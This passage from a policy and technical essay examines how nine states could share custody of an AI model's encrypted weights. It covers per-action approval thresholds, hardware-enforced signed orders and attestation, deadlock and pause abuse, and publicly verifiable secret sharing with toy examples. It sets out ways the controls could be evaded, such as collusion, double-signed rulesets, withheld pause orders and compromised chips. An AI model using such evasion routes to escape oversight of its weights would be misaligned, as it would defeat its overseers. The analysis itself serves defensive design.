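A treaty could require any state that withholds its approval to publish its conditions immediately, and ask a technical panel to assess them. Hungary never published the eleven demands it gave Ukraine in 2024, and neither government has published the June agreement. Tárnok suggests that secrecy may have let each government present the deal more freely at home. Publication would expose any demands a state added after the others had met its original ones, though it would not reveal the state's motives. Some safety concerns will depend on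 secret intelligence, so the panel would need a way to hear them privately.

### Making refusal less profitable

The best protection is to have more willing holders than the quorum needs, because this limits how much any one holder can demand for its approval, without anyone having to judge motives. The EU has sometimes acted without a member that refused, in a similar way, by working outside its formal rules. In 2022 its other 26 members presented a UN resolution on Russia's human rights record after Hungary had blocked joint EU action, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Orban Is Gone. Now the EU Unanimity Rule Should Go Too* (2026). But if the spare holders all come from one bloc, they could refuse together.

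Refusing is also less attractive if the holdout loses something by it. Suppose unanimity applies, eight states each value access at 10 units, and the ninth gains nothing from access because it has a good model of its own. An even split of the 80 units would give the ninth a payment of 8.9. If it would lose 5 units by refusing, the same calculation gives a payment of 4.4, and if it would lose 10, the payment falls to zero. The loss could come from its own need for the model or from a deposit that it forfeits by refusing.

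Denying access to a government that refuses to approve a release targets holdouts better than taking a deposit does. A government that believes the model is too dangerous to run loses little if excluded from using it, while a holdout that wants both the model and a payment loses a lot. The exclusion should cover only the release in dispute, because a broader one would punish a cautious state by cutting its hospitals off from other models. Exclusion would do little to restrain a country with strong models of its own.

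Formal penalties against a holdout work only if its allies cannot block them. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights under Article 7 of its treaty, but FIIA, a Finnish foreign-policy institute, points out that all the other members must agree. Informal pressure has worked better at times. In December 2023, Hungary's Viktor Orbán left the room for a "coffee break" so that the other leaders could agree to open membership negotiations with Ukraine. A custodian can step aside like that only if the others hold enough shares to meet the threshold, and suspending its vote would not supply a missing share.

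A deadline has the same limitation. It helps if there is a penalty for missing it, but otherwise it may show the holdout how desperate the others are. Ukraine risked running short of money by June 2026, so every week of delay hurt it more than Hungary. A hospital system that had lost its AI service would be in a similar position.

The members could also agree on a fee per share in advance. A fee of 1 unit would cut the requester's bill under unanimity from 80 units to 8, if nobody demanded more. However, a fee for each decryption would reward governments for approving dangerous requests. It would be safer to pay them for keeping their shares in working order, which they can demonstrate in rehearsals.

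Bundling decisions gives a key-holder fewer chances to bargain. In June 2026, EU leaders backed renewing economic sanctions on Russia for twelve months at a time instead of six, according to TVP World's *Ukraine opens first EU accession talks as Hungary drops veto*. Custodians could approve a year's routine uses together, or let existing permissions continue automatically. But a bundle also gives a holdout more to block. Because the EU had tied Moldova's negotiations to Ukraine's, Orbán's veto held up Moldova too (Eunews, 2026). By contrast, separating Finland's NATO application from Sweden's let Finland join eleven months before Sweden.

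### Leverage as a reason to join

The power to hold out may be a weaker state's main reason to join. The eight smaller founders in Forethought's proposal would have so few votes that most of their influence would come from their key shares. In the Baron–Ferejohn example, three states get nothing under six-of-nine, but none is left out under unanimity. A small country that expects the others to ignore it could reasonably insist on a veto.

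Holding out can also benefit others. The 2023 NATO statement described Turkey's security concerns as legitimate, and OSW expects Polish schools in Ukraine to gain from the rights that Hungary negotiated. If custodians removed all this leverage, neutral states might stay away, and the remaining members would be more likely to belong to a single alliance and could collude.

But unanimity may also hurt weaker states. A country with no advanced model of its own will probably need the shared one most urgently, and a richer member could withhold approval until that country paid for access. Six-of-nine is better for most small states, since any four of them can block a release together but no member can block one alone. If some small states still want more, the treaty could guarantee them computing time or a share of the revenue, which they would receive without having to threaten to keep the model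 locked.

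## Setting different thresholds for different actions

Under a single six-of-nine rule, pausing the model for a week requires approval from as many states as permanently publishing its weights. The members could instead set a separate threshold for each action, as long as the key and the hardware can enforce them.

### A threshold for each action

The earlier cost rule weighed the harm of a leak against the harm of a denial. When states vote on proposals, the best threshold also depends on how many of the proposals are bad. Li and Hai combine the two considerations in one number:

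κ = (bad proposals ÷ good proposals) × (harm of approving a bad one ÷ harm of refusing a good one)

Suppose each of the nine states independently approves 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones. Both error rates are 10%, as before, so the break-even points are the same, with κ in place of the cost ratio.

| κ | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| 1/729 to 1/9 | 4 |
| 1/9 to 9 | 5 |
| 9 to 729 | 6 |
| 729 to 59,049 | 7 |
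| 59,049 to 4.8 million | 8 |

Approving a bad proposal does less harm if the members can reverse the decision. Suppose refusing a good proposal does 1 unit of harm, because the members can vote again next week. A bad use of the model does 10 units of harm a day, and the members take ten days to notice and cancel it, for a total of 100 units. If bad proposals are as common as good ones, κ is 100 and the best threshold is six. If nobody could cancel the use, ten years of the same harm would come to 36,500 units, and the best threshold would be seven.

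The next table applies this to the main decisions a custody group would face. The inputs are guesses.

| Action | Bad proposals per good one | Harm of wrongly acting ÷ wrongly refusing | κ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing the model | 10 | 1/1,000 | 1/100 | 4 |
| Continuing to run it for members | 1/10 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Tightening safeguards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Approving a new use | 1 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
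| Resharing among the same holders | 1/10 | 1,000 | 100 | 6 |
| Loosening safeguards | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 7 |
| Admitting or expelling a holder | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 7 |
| Destroying the weights | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 7 |
| Releasing readable weights | 10 | 36,500 | 365,000 | 8 |

A pause gets the lowest threshold because a false alarm only interrupts service for a few days, while ignoring a real one could be disastrous. Destruction is permanent, but the members could train or buy another model. Most proposals to release readable weights would be bad, since members can usually get what they need by running the model. Even Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from a company that publishes its own models' weights, calls release irreversible and recommends doing it in stages.

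Each band in the first table covers an 81-fold range of κ, so governments can disagree widely about the inputs and still choose the same threshold. But some results change with small differences in κ. For example, loosening safeguards would need only six approvals if κ were 700 instead of 1,000. Li and Hai suggest estimating the share of bad proposals from past cases, but a new custody group would have none.

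A separate argument for requiring more than a simple majority applies when an action is permanent. In *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, Messner and Polborn (2012) model a group that can approve an irreversible project now or vote again after its members learn more about how it affects them. In their symmetric case, a simple majority is best if the group must decide once and for all. If it can wait, the best majority is between 63.6% and 66.7%, whatever the number of voters. A higher threshold makes a bad project less likely to pass later, so even voters who would gain from a project today become more willing to wait.

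With nine parties, a two-thirds threshold requires six approvals. The quorum model does not account for catastrophes, so the case for requiring eight approvals to release weights depends on how much harm a wrongful release would do.

Requiring all nine might add less protection than it seems to. Li and Hai show that if voters err together more often on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a large majority.

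### The easiest route to readable weights

With a single six-of-nine key, the members cannot enforce most of these thresholds. Once six states decrypt the weights to run the model, they have a readable copy. They can remove the safeguards, ignore a pause or publish the weights, and no vote can stop them. They can also divide the key again among themselves under a lower threshold.

The real threshold for a release is the smallest number of states that can obtain readable weights by any means. If the treaty requires eight states for a release but six can decrypt the model to run it, the real threshold is six.

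Destruction has a similar problem, because any four states can make the encrypted model useless without a vote by deleting their own key shares.

The members can enforce a higher threshold for release only if the states that run the model never get the readable weights.

### Separate keys and signed orders

Protecting the same weights with two keys that have different thresholds does not help, because a group that meets the lower threshold can ignore the higher one. The members could instead lock a less capable version of the model under a five-of-nine key and the full model under an eight-of-nine key, and the mathematics would enforce both thresholds. They would have to trust that the weaker version is much less dangerous and that nobody could easily restore the missing abilities. Thinking Machines Lab is still researching whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general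 intelligence.

For a single model, the members can divide the key between the states and a set of approved machines, which then act much like a state whose share is required. The dealer again splits the key, 13, into 6 and 7, and shares the 7 among the nine states with a threshold of six. The dealer seals the 6 inside the approved machines and also shares it among the states with a threshold of eight.

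To run the model, six states send decryption shares that combine to give c⁷. The machine multiplies this by its own c⁶ to get c¹³, which opens the file, and decrypts the weights in protected memory. Outside the machine, those six states can recover only the 7, which gives them no information about the 13. Eight states can recover both numbers and release the weights.

The states can also use signed orders to set what the machine may do with the weights once it has them. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) are designed to follow such orders. In a FlexHEG, a small processor monitors the AI chip and can restrict what it does, and a protective case resists tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short program that such a processor could use to check an update. The program counts valid signatures from different authorised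 signers and accepts the update once there are k of them. Different kinds of update can require different numbers of signatures.

A threshold signature does the same job more compactly. The states hold shares of a signing key, and any k of them can jointly produce one signature. These shares cannot decrypt anything, so the states can set a signing threshold for each action without changing the decryption threshold. However, a signature restricts only machines that check it.

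Before contributing a decryption share, a state needs evidence that the machine is running the agreed software. Protected chips can supply this through attestation, a signed statement that identifies the software.

In September 2026, OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a format that lets a model's builder set conditions a customer's machine must meet before it can decrypt the weights. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the machine first asks a key broker for a single-use challenge, then returns an attestation tied to that challenge, to its software and to a fresh encryption key. If the attestation meets the builder's conditions, the broker sends the model's key in a form that only that machine can open. The machine must keep renewing its permission, and must stop and wipe the key if the permission lapses.

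OPAQUE's format assumes a single owner, so nine states would have to replace the builder's signature with signatures from the required number of states. They should also avoid using a single broker, because it holds the whole key. Instead, each state could check the attestation itself before sending its decryption share.

Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE ran the exchange on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, though its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. A valid attestation cannot show whether an attacker has already extracted the chip's signing key. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* adds that attestation does not remove any function the approved software has for exporting the weights. A software update is therefore another way to obtain readable weights, so it needs as many approvals as a release.

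| Design | What stops six states from releasing the weights | What the members must trust |
|---|---|---|
| One six-of-nine key | Nothing | That no six states collude |
| Separate keys for a weaker and a full model | Encryption | That nobody can restore the missing abilities |
| Key split between states and machines | The number sealed in the machines | The chips, their software and their hosts |
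| Whole key in the machines, with signed orders | The machines' software | The same, even while the model is not running |

Splitting the key protects an idle model better than storing the whole key in the machines, because a thief who breaks into an idle machine doesn't get the whole key. It gives no extra protection once the model is running. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that extracting a model may take only one compromised device.

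Under the proposed factory checks, inspectors would test about one finished device in a thousand. This would give them a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 0.1% chance of catching a single compromised device.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. This would guard against a hidden back door in either processor, but both blocs would still have to trust the case around the part that compares the outputs. The members should probably also run the model on only a few machines, at sites that several states guard together.

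### How the members could change the rules

The members will need to change the machines' rules as they find faults and learn more about the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a rule that lets a large model run only with particular safeguards. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design for changing such rules, every approver must sign a new ruleset, which expires after perhaps three months unless a majority of approvers extend it.

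The approvers are expected to be a few major states or blocs, with smaller states perhaps sharing one seat. Unanimity prevents some approvers from using the rules against another. But it also lets the approver most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can be, and every extra approver slows agreement.

The alternative is a k-of-n vote. Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority could then target one country, for instance by slowing down a type of chip that country mainly uses. A major state would therefore want enough votes to block a change alone. Aarne and Petrie give this number as n−k, but it is n−k+1, as with key shares. Under a six-of-nine vote, a state that negotiated for three votes would not have a veto, because the other six votes could pass the change. It would need four.

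Expiry dates force everyone to install new rules. Without them, a state could wait until the others had accepted a restriction and keep using the old version. But if every approver has to sign each renewal, any one of them can threaten to lock down all the chips by refusing to sign. In the worst case, a state that has secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips refuses to sign, and everyone else's chips lock down.

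Letting a smaller group extend the old rules solves the hostage problem but makes double-signing possible. If one approver can extend the old rules alone, it can publicly sign a stricter ruleset and secretly sign an extension of the old one for its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer ruleset existed.

Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies:

- Extensions could need more signatures, though too high a number brings the hostage problem back. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two can still hold the third hostage.
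- Chips could prove remotely which version they are running, but a government might claim that some of its chips were lost in transit.
- Each approver could keep its signing key in hardware that numbers every signature and will not sign two conflicting orders. They leave the details to further research.

A fallback ruleset would make a deadlock less disruptive. When a chip's rules expired, it would revert to a restricted set of permitted uses instead of shutting down. States might then accept losing a vote more readily, because they would always keep some access. However, Petrie and Aarne note that if the members can never withdraw the fallback, they cannot fix a security flaw in it without the users' cooperation.

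### A schedule for nine states

The next table adapts these ideas to the nine custodians. It assumes that the key is split between states and machines as described above, and that the machines check signed orders.

| Action | Approvals needed | Refusals that block it | If the vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing the model | 4 | 6 | The model keeps running |
| Renewing members' access for a week | 5 | 5 | Only fallback uses continue |
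| Tightening safeguards | 5 | 5 | Safeguards stay as they are |
| Approving a new use | 6 | 4 | The machines do not allow it |
| Resharing among the same holders | 6 | 4 | Old shares stay in use |
| Loosening safeguards within agreed limits | 7 | 3 | Safeguards stay as they are |
| Admitting or expelling a holder | 7 | 3 | Membership stays the same |
| Destroying the weights | 7 | 3 | The weights stay encrypted |
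| Installing new software | 8 | 2 | The old version stays |
| Releasing readable weights | 8 | 2 | The weights stay encrypted |

Safeguards need limits that seven states cannot change. Otherwise the seven could loosen the safeguards until the machine output its own weights. Loosening the safeguards beyond those limits counts as new software and takes eight approvals.

Members could also use expulsion to get around the release threshold. If the treaty stated the release rule as eight-ninths of the members, seven states could expel the other two and then release the weights with their seven votes. The rule should therefore require eight states, however many members there are. Seven states can change who takes part in routine decisions, but the approval of eight should be required to change who can approve a release.

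### Deadlock

Suppose three of the nine states refuse to approve anything. They can block a release, new software, looser safeguards, destruction and changes of membership. The other six can still run the model, approve new uses and replace lost shares. If a fourth state joins them in refusing, new uses stop but existing ones continue. A fifth refusal can end the existing uses too, leaving only the fallback uses, which all nine states approved when they signed the treaty.

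Deadlock is most likely over weekly renewals because there are 52 of them a year. If each state independently has a 10% chance of refusing each renewal, the chance that at least one renewal fails during the year is 4.5% with a threshold of five, 35% with a threshold of six, and 94% with a threshold of seven.

The threshold of eight for new software causes a different problem, because two states could block an urgent security repair. Four of the other states could pause the model during negotiations, which would protect the weights but leave users without the model until it resumed.

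Losing shares could also cause a permanent deadlock. If each state has a 2% chance of losing its share of the number sealed in the machines, the chance that at least two states lose theirs is 1.3%. If that happened, the remaining states could never release the weights. They could keep running the model only as long as a working machine could pass its sealed number to new ones.

### Contradictory orders

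Suppose one order needs signatures from a of the nine states and another needs b. If both are approved, at least a+b−9 states have signed both. As before, this overlap must exceed the number of hostile states, assumed here to be two.

| Pair of orders | Smallest overlap | Safe with two hostile states |
|---|---|---|
| Two rival membership lists (7 and 7) | 5 | Yes |
| Looser and tighter safeguards (7 and 5) | 3 | Yes |
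| A new use and tighter safeguards (6 and 5) | 2 | No |
| A renewal and a pause (5 and 4) | 0 | No |

Each unsafe pair combines a permissive order with a restrictive one, so the machines can follow the restrictive one, provided they receive it. A host government could deliver this week's renewal to its machines but withhold a pause order, and the model would keep running until the renewal expired.

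Daily renewals would shorten that delay, but they would raise the chance of at least one failure a year from 4.5% to 28%. A better solution is a daily message, signed by at least three states, that gives the serial number of the latest order. The machines would stop if they did not receive it. If only two states are hostile, at least one of the three signers is honest and will not sign an outdated number once it has heard of the pause. The message would be blocked only if at least seven states refused to sign it. If each had a 10% chance of refusing on a given day, that would happen on about one day in 330,000.

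### Abuse of the pause

Four states can already block a new decryption by withholding their key shares, so a pause threshold of four gives no new group the power to stop the model. It only lets four states act faster. A threshold of three would let a single three-member bloc stop the model. It would also make a mistaken pause about six times as likely, if each state has a 10% chance of misreading an incident as an emergency.

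Four hostile states might still pause the model repeatedly to extract concessions. The treaty could limit each pause to seven days, let any five states lift it after 48 hours, and allow each state to sign only one pause every 90 days. The four could then stop the model about 2% of the time if the other five all agreed to lift each pause. If one of the five sided with them or could not respond, they could stop it about 8% of the time.

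Those averages understate the danger, because hostile states could time a pause to coincide with their cyberattack on the members that use the model for defence. Exempting defensive uses from the pause would leave a possibly dangerous model running. Keeping an older, well-tested model available under a separate key would be safer, because pausing the new model would not affect it.

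## Proving publicly which state did not contribute its share

Suppose the members approve a request under a six-of-nine threshold, but only five valid shares arrive and the model stays locked. One state that sent no share claims the dealer gave it a bad one years ago. A second state claims it sent a good share and the combiner lost it. Shamir's scheme gives the other members no way to check either claim. Publicly verifiable secret sharing (PVSS) creates a record that settles the claim about the dealer, and careful rules for submitting shares can settle most claims about the combiner.

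### Private checks and public ones

*A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Feldman, 1987) describes a way for each participant to check its own share. The dealer draws a polynomial p as usual and privately sends participant i the value p(i). The dealer also publishes a public number g raised to the power of each coefficient, modulo a large prime. Multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, so anyone can combine the published numbers to get g raised to the power p(i). Participant i then checks that this matches g raised to the power of its own share. The published numbers do not reveal the coefficients, because recovering an exponent (a discrete logarithm) is impractical at realistic sizes.

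A dealer's signature on each share would not be enough. As Feldman pointed out, a dishonest dealer can sign bad shares, and different groups would then recover different secrets.

Feldman's check also exposes a false share that a participant announces during recovery. But only the recipient sees the dealer's private message. A state that wanted an excuse could claim its share had failed the check, and outsiders could not tell whether the state or the dealer was lying.

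Under the scheme in Stadler's *Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing* (1996), a state cannot credibly claim that the dealer sent it a bad share. The dealer encrypts each share to its recipient's public key, publishes all the encrypted shares, and proves that each contains the right value. Anyone can check the proofs, even before the recipients decrypt their shares. Stadler had in mind key escrow and anonymous electronic cash, where a judge might need to identify a payer.

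*A Simple Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing Scheme* (Schoenmakers, 1999) made the proofs much shorter. It also added a requirement that participants prove the shares they release are correct, which matters more for custody than the shorter proofs do. For a six-of-nine rule, the dealer publishes 25 numbers of 32 bytes each, or about 800 bytes.

### Schoenmakers's scheme with three states

This example uses a 2-of-3 rule, with all results reduced modulo 23. The scheme has two public bases, g = 2 and G = 3. Both give 1 when raised to the power 11, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. A real system must use bases for which nobody knows what power of one equals the other.

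Each state picks a private key x and registers the public key 3ˣ. The dealer then draws a polynomial, here

p(i) = 5 + 4i (mod 11)

The secret is 3⁵ mod 23 = 13. The dealer publishes the commitments 2⁵ mod 23 = 9 and 2⁴ mod 23 = 16, and encrypts state i's share by raising that state's public key to the power p(i).

| State | Private key x | Public key 3ˣ | p(i) | 2 to the power p(i) | Encrypted share | Decrypted share |
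|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 9 | 16 |

The private keys and the values of p(i) stay secret, but anyone can calculate the fifth column from the commitments. For state 1, it is 9 × 16 = 144, which leaves remainder 6. Multiplying that by 16 and taking the remainder again gives state 2's value, and repeating the step gives state 3's.

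The dealer now has to show that state 1's encrypted share is correct without revealing that p(1) is 9. That means proving that the same exponent turns 2 into 6 and turns state 1's public key, 9, into the encrypted share, 2. Schoenmakers uses a proof devised by David Chaum and Torben Pedersen. To show that one hidden exponent α turns g₁ into h₁ and g₂ into h₂:

1. The prover picks a random number w and publishes a₁ = g₁ʷ and a₂ = g₂ʷ.
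2. A hash of the published numbers supplies a challenge c, which the prover cannot choose.
3. The prover publishes r = w − αc.
4. Anyone can check that g₁ʳ × h₁ᶜ = a₁ and g₂ʳ × h₂ᶜ = a₂.

If the dealer picks w = 3, it publishes 8 and 16. If the challenge is 5, the response is 3 − 9 × 5 = −42, or 2 modulo 11. A checker computes 2² × 6⁵ and 9² × 2⁵, gets 8 and 16, and accepts the proof.

If the two exponents differed, only one of the 11 possible challenges would have an answer that passes, so a cheating dealer would succeed one time in 11 here, but practically never at realistic sizes. If any proof fails, the members reject the dealing and start again. If all pass, no state can later claim that it received a bad share.

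To contribute, state 1 removes its private key from the exponent. Its key is 2, and 2 × 6 = 12 leaves remainder 1 modulo 11, so it raises its encrypted share to the power 6. The result is 64, or 18 modulo 23, and state 1 posts 18. It then uses the same kind of proof to show that one exponent, its private key, turns 3 into 9 and 18 into 2. With w = 4 and a challenge of 5, it publishes 12 and 4 and responds with 5, and both checks succeed. If it followed the same steps but posted 6 instead of 18, its second published number would be 8, but the checker would get 18, so the second check would fail.

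States 1 and 2 have the multipliers 2 and −1, which Shamir's formula gives. In this scheme the multipliers become exponents, so the combiner computes

18² ÷ 9 = 36, which leaves remainder 13

Everyone can see that state 3 contributed nothing. A false value of 6 from state 1 would have made the result 4 instead of 13, but its proof fails, so the combiner can discard it.

Schoenmakers intended the scheme for elections, where everybody may learn the result. Custodians want the result kept secret, but anyone who reads 18 and 9 in the log can compute it, 13. Each state would therefore have to encrypt its contribution so that only the machine that will run the model can read it, and use a somewhat longer proof of the same kind to show that the encrypted value is right.

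### Doing without a dealer

The dealer in this example knows the secret. If the dealer is the developer and uses a new secret for each model, this adds less risk than it seems to, because the developer already had the weights. But a developer that deleted several terabytes of weights could still keep a 32-byte key on a slip of paper. Nobody should hold all of a long-term key that will open every future model.

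In distributed key generation, every state deals its own random secret, and the joint secret is the product of them all, reduced modulo 23 in this example. If the three states deal 13, 4 and 9, the product is 468, which leaves remainder 8, so the joint secret is 8. The encrypted shares multiply in the same way. If state 1's three encrypted shares are 2, 8 and 16, their product leaves remainder 3, and state 1 decrypts only that number. No state knows the joint secret, but any two can recover it together.

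For a lasting public key, each state needs its exponent p(i), but Schoenmakers's scheme gives it only 3 to the power p(i). Stadler's slower scheme encrypts the exponents, so the states could combine nine dealings made with it into one key pair. The developer would encrypt each new model with the public key without learning the private key. To open a model, each state would apply its exponent to the file's header, as in ordinary threshold decryption, and attach a Chaum–Pedersen proof.

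Key generation takes several rounds of messages, and a state that deals last could influence the resulting key by choosing its commitments after seeing the others'. The states can limit this by publishing a hash of each dealing before revealing any of them.

Dealing new key shares for each model is simpler. In a talk at the US standards agency NIST, *Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing and Its Use in Threshold Cryptography*, Schoenmakers (2020) said a major advantage of PVSS is that participants can be chosen freely each time. A custody group whose membership is likely to change might prefer this approach, if it can accept that the developer once knew each model's key.

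### What a missing contribution proves

The log supports some accusations much better than others.

| What the log contains | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A valid dealing | The state's encrypted share is correct | Whether the state still has its private key |
| A signed contribution with a valid proof | The share is correct | Whether the government or a thief sent it |
| A signed contribution with an invalid proof | Someone used the state's signing key to send a false share | Whether the cause was malice, theft or faulty software |
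| A signed refusal | The state's representatives chose not to contribute | Whether the treaty allowed them to refuse |
| Nothing by the deadline | No valid contribution reached the log in time | Why |

An empty entry justifies less suspicion when innocent faults are common. Suppose a state deliberately refuses 2% of requests, the average veto rate in the Security Council, and a fault stops it from contributing to 2% of the others. When its share is missing, the chance that it refused is only 51%. If a successful rehearsal the week before makes a fault a tenth as likely, the chance rises to 91%. A record of rehearsals may therefore be more useful than a more elaborate proof.

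A lost key is the hardest excuse to test, since nobody can prove that they no longer have a number. When a trustee of the cryptologists' association reported losing a key in 2025, people had to take the trustee's word for it. The members could treat every such claim as true but require the state to register a new public key and accept a new share within, say, two weeks, so that the excuse would not work for long. Issuing the new share requires six working shares, however, so this does not help when the loss has already locked the model.

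States should also prove at registration that they know their private keys. Otherwise a state could register a public key copied from someone else and be unable to decrypt anything from the start.

A cyberattack can destroy a key or lock the machine that holds it. The evidence would be on the victim's own computers, which a government may not want foreign inspectors to see. It could show them to one neutral state or a technical panel instead. If it refuses even that, the other states have some reason to doubt that an attack happened, but intelligence agencies also have good reasons to refuse.

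Blocked communications should be a weak excuse for failing to contribute, because each contribution is signed and can be verified even if the messenger is not trusted. A signed contribution takes up only a few hundred bytes, so a diplomat could carry it on paper to any other member's embassy or read it out over a satellite phone. Signatures designed to resist quantum computers are longer but would still fit on a few pages. The treaty should let states submit contributions by all these routes.

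A government may also refuse openly because it considers the request unlawful. Software can check whether six states signed an authorisation, but not whether a supplier cut off a member or whether the treaty permits the proposed use. The log shows what the state did, and a court or panel has to decide whether it was entitled to refuse. The state would benefit from posting its reasons before the deadline, because reasons given afterwards would look like an excuse.

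### What the log and the deadline rules need

To support even these limited conclusions, the log must contain:

- the registered public keys, and either the full dealing or signed confirmation from every state that its share passed the check
- the exact request, its serial number, and a hash of the file to be opened
- the signed authorisation and the treaty clause it relies on
- every contribution, refusal and report of a fault, with its time of arrival
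- the results of rehearsals

A single log operator could delete a contribution and make an innocent state look guilty. Each of the nine states should therefore keep its own copy of the log and sign a receipt for each contribution it receives. If up to two states are hostile, a contribution should count as timely once three states have signed receipts for it, because at least one of the three is honest. Two hostile states then could not hide a contribution that reached the others or backdate a late one for an ally.

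The deadline should run from the time the request appears in the log, and states should be required to check the log every day. Otherwise a state could claim that nobody told it. A state that reports a fault might get one 48-hour extension, perhaps once a year.

The members should ask all nine states to contribute every time, even though six shares are enough. If they stopped at six, the other three could say that their shares weren't needed, and nobody could tell from the log whether one of them had lost its key.

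With a live public log, a state that sees five contributions knows that its own share is now pivotal and can demand concessions for it. To prevent this, every state could send a sealed message of the same length, containing either a contribution or a refusal, and the machine could announce who contributed only after the deadline.

### Whether exposure changes behaviour

Human rights research gives only modest support to the idea that exposure improves governments' behaviour. Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) compared public criticism of 145 countries with their conduct from 1975 to 2000. Criticised governments reduced some abuses afterwards but continued or increased others. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten's *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018) examined the UN's reviews of members' human rights records. Governments criticised their strategic partners less harshly, but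 were more likely to accept a recommendation from a partner than a nearly identical one from another state.

A silent state's allies are the custodians most likely to influence it, but also the least likely to criticise it. A public log might help a little, because an ally could no longer pretend that the facts were unclear, but it would not make the ally more willing to speak.

Governments should respond more readily to public pressure over a withheld share than over most human rights abuses, because they can supply the share in minutes without weakening their hold on power. But some refusals will be popular at home, and publicity did not stop Russia's vetoes in the Security Council or Hungary's in the EU.

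Recording an answer from all nine states would at least stop a government from hiding behind another's veto, as Ovádek suspects some EU members do. Even a small reduction in refusals would be valuable. If exposure cut each state's chance of refusing from 10% to 8%, the chance of a block under six-of-nine would fall from 0.83% to 0.37%.

If six contributions are required and only five arrive, the model stays locked, even with perfect proof of which state withheld the sixth. But the proof can trigger a penalty without a vote that the state's allies could block. A state that submits a false contribution could automatically lose its deposit once it has had a chance to report a stolen signing key. If a state submits nothing, a hearing should come before any penalty, since the log cannot show why the contribution is missing.

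### Encrypted shares that anyone can keep

In Shamir's scheme, a group with too few shares learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power it has. PVSS loses this protection because, as Schoenmakers accepts, a secret shared entirely over public channels "will only be hidden computationally". Someone could copy the log today and recover the secret later if the underlying mathematical problem becomes solvable.

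In the small example, an attacker could recover the secret from the dealer's first published commitment, 9. By trying the powers of 2 in turn, the attacker finds that 2⁵ leaves remainder 9, then calculates the secret from 3⁵, which leaves remainder 13. The attacker needs no share and no state's private key. A large quantum computer could do the same at realistic sizes with Shor's algorithm, a method for finding discrete logarithms quickly.

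An outsider would still need the encrypted weights, but every member has a copy. A six-of-nine rule would in effect become one-of-nine. If each state has the usual 10% chance of being willing to leak, and every member could do the calculation, the chance of a leak would rise from 0.0064% to 61%. Resharing would not help, because it keeps the same key. The lasting key used for threshold decryption has the same weakness, since its public half is also a power of g.

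*Proof in a Bottle* (Jakobsson and Finlow-Bates, 2026) explains that a quantum attacker can recover the secret from Feldman's commitments but not from Pedersen's later version. Pedersen's version multiplies in a random power of a second base, so that every possible secret fits the published number equally well. With the bases 2 and 3, for example, 2⁵ × 3¹ and 2² × 3⁰ both leave remainder 4 when divided by 23, so the secret could be 5 or 2. However, a quantum attacker could make false shares pass the check in Pedersen's version, and different groups of states might then recover different secrets.

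Jakobsson and Finlow-Bates observe that this forgery matters only if the attacker can still change which shares count. They propose that the dealer record a hash of each share, mixed with a random number, in a permanent public ledger before quantum computers can break the commitments. The ledger must also move to quantum-resistant signatures in time. They work for a company that offers the technique for licence. The technique does not protect encrypted shares in a public log, because their dealer sends the shares privately.

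A post-quantum PVSS scheme has to protect the shares as well. It usually does this with lattices, grids of points in many dimensions, in which certain problems seem hard even for quantum computers. *Practical Non-interactive Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing with Thousands of Parties* (2022), by Gentry, Halevi and Lyubashevsky, uses lattice encryption for the shares but discrete logarithms for the proofs. This division is sensible because the encryption has to last for decades, while a proof only needs to be reliable when someone checks it. According to Jakobsson and Finlow-Bates, the drawbacks of fully lattice-based verification are large keys, complicated proofs and a high risk of software bugs.

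### The warnings of late 2026

Flaws in existing cryptography may be a nearer threat than quantum computers. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found flaws in some widely used internet cryptography while testing its own unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, not in any particular software. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not publish their methods. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

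*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reported that neither company named the affected systems, and that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had not named them either when it urged a faster transition three days earlier. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing. His advice, in a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), covered "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". Modern versions of Schoenmakers's scheme normally use elliptic curves. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and they could collect encrypted key shares from a public log without having to intercept them.

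Researchers also found attacks on the replacements this year. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July researchers used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no production system depended on it. In November, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on structured lattices, the kind used in NIST's main post-quantum standards. These results are unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses, which do not affect the NIST standards.

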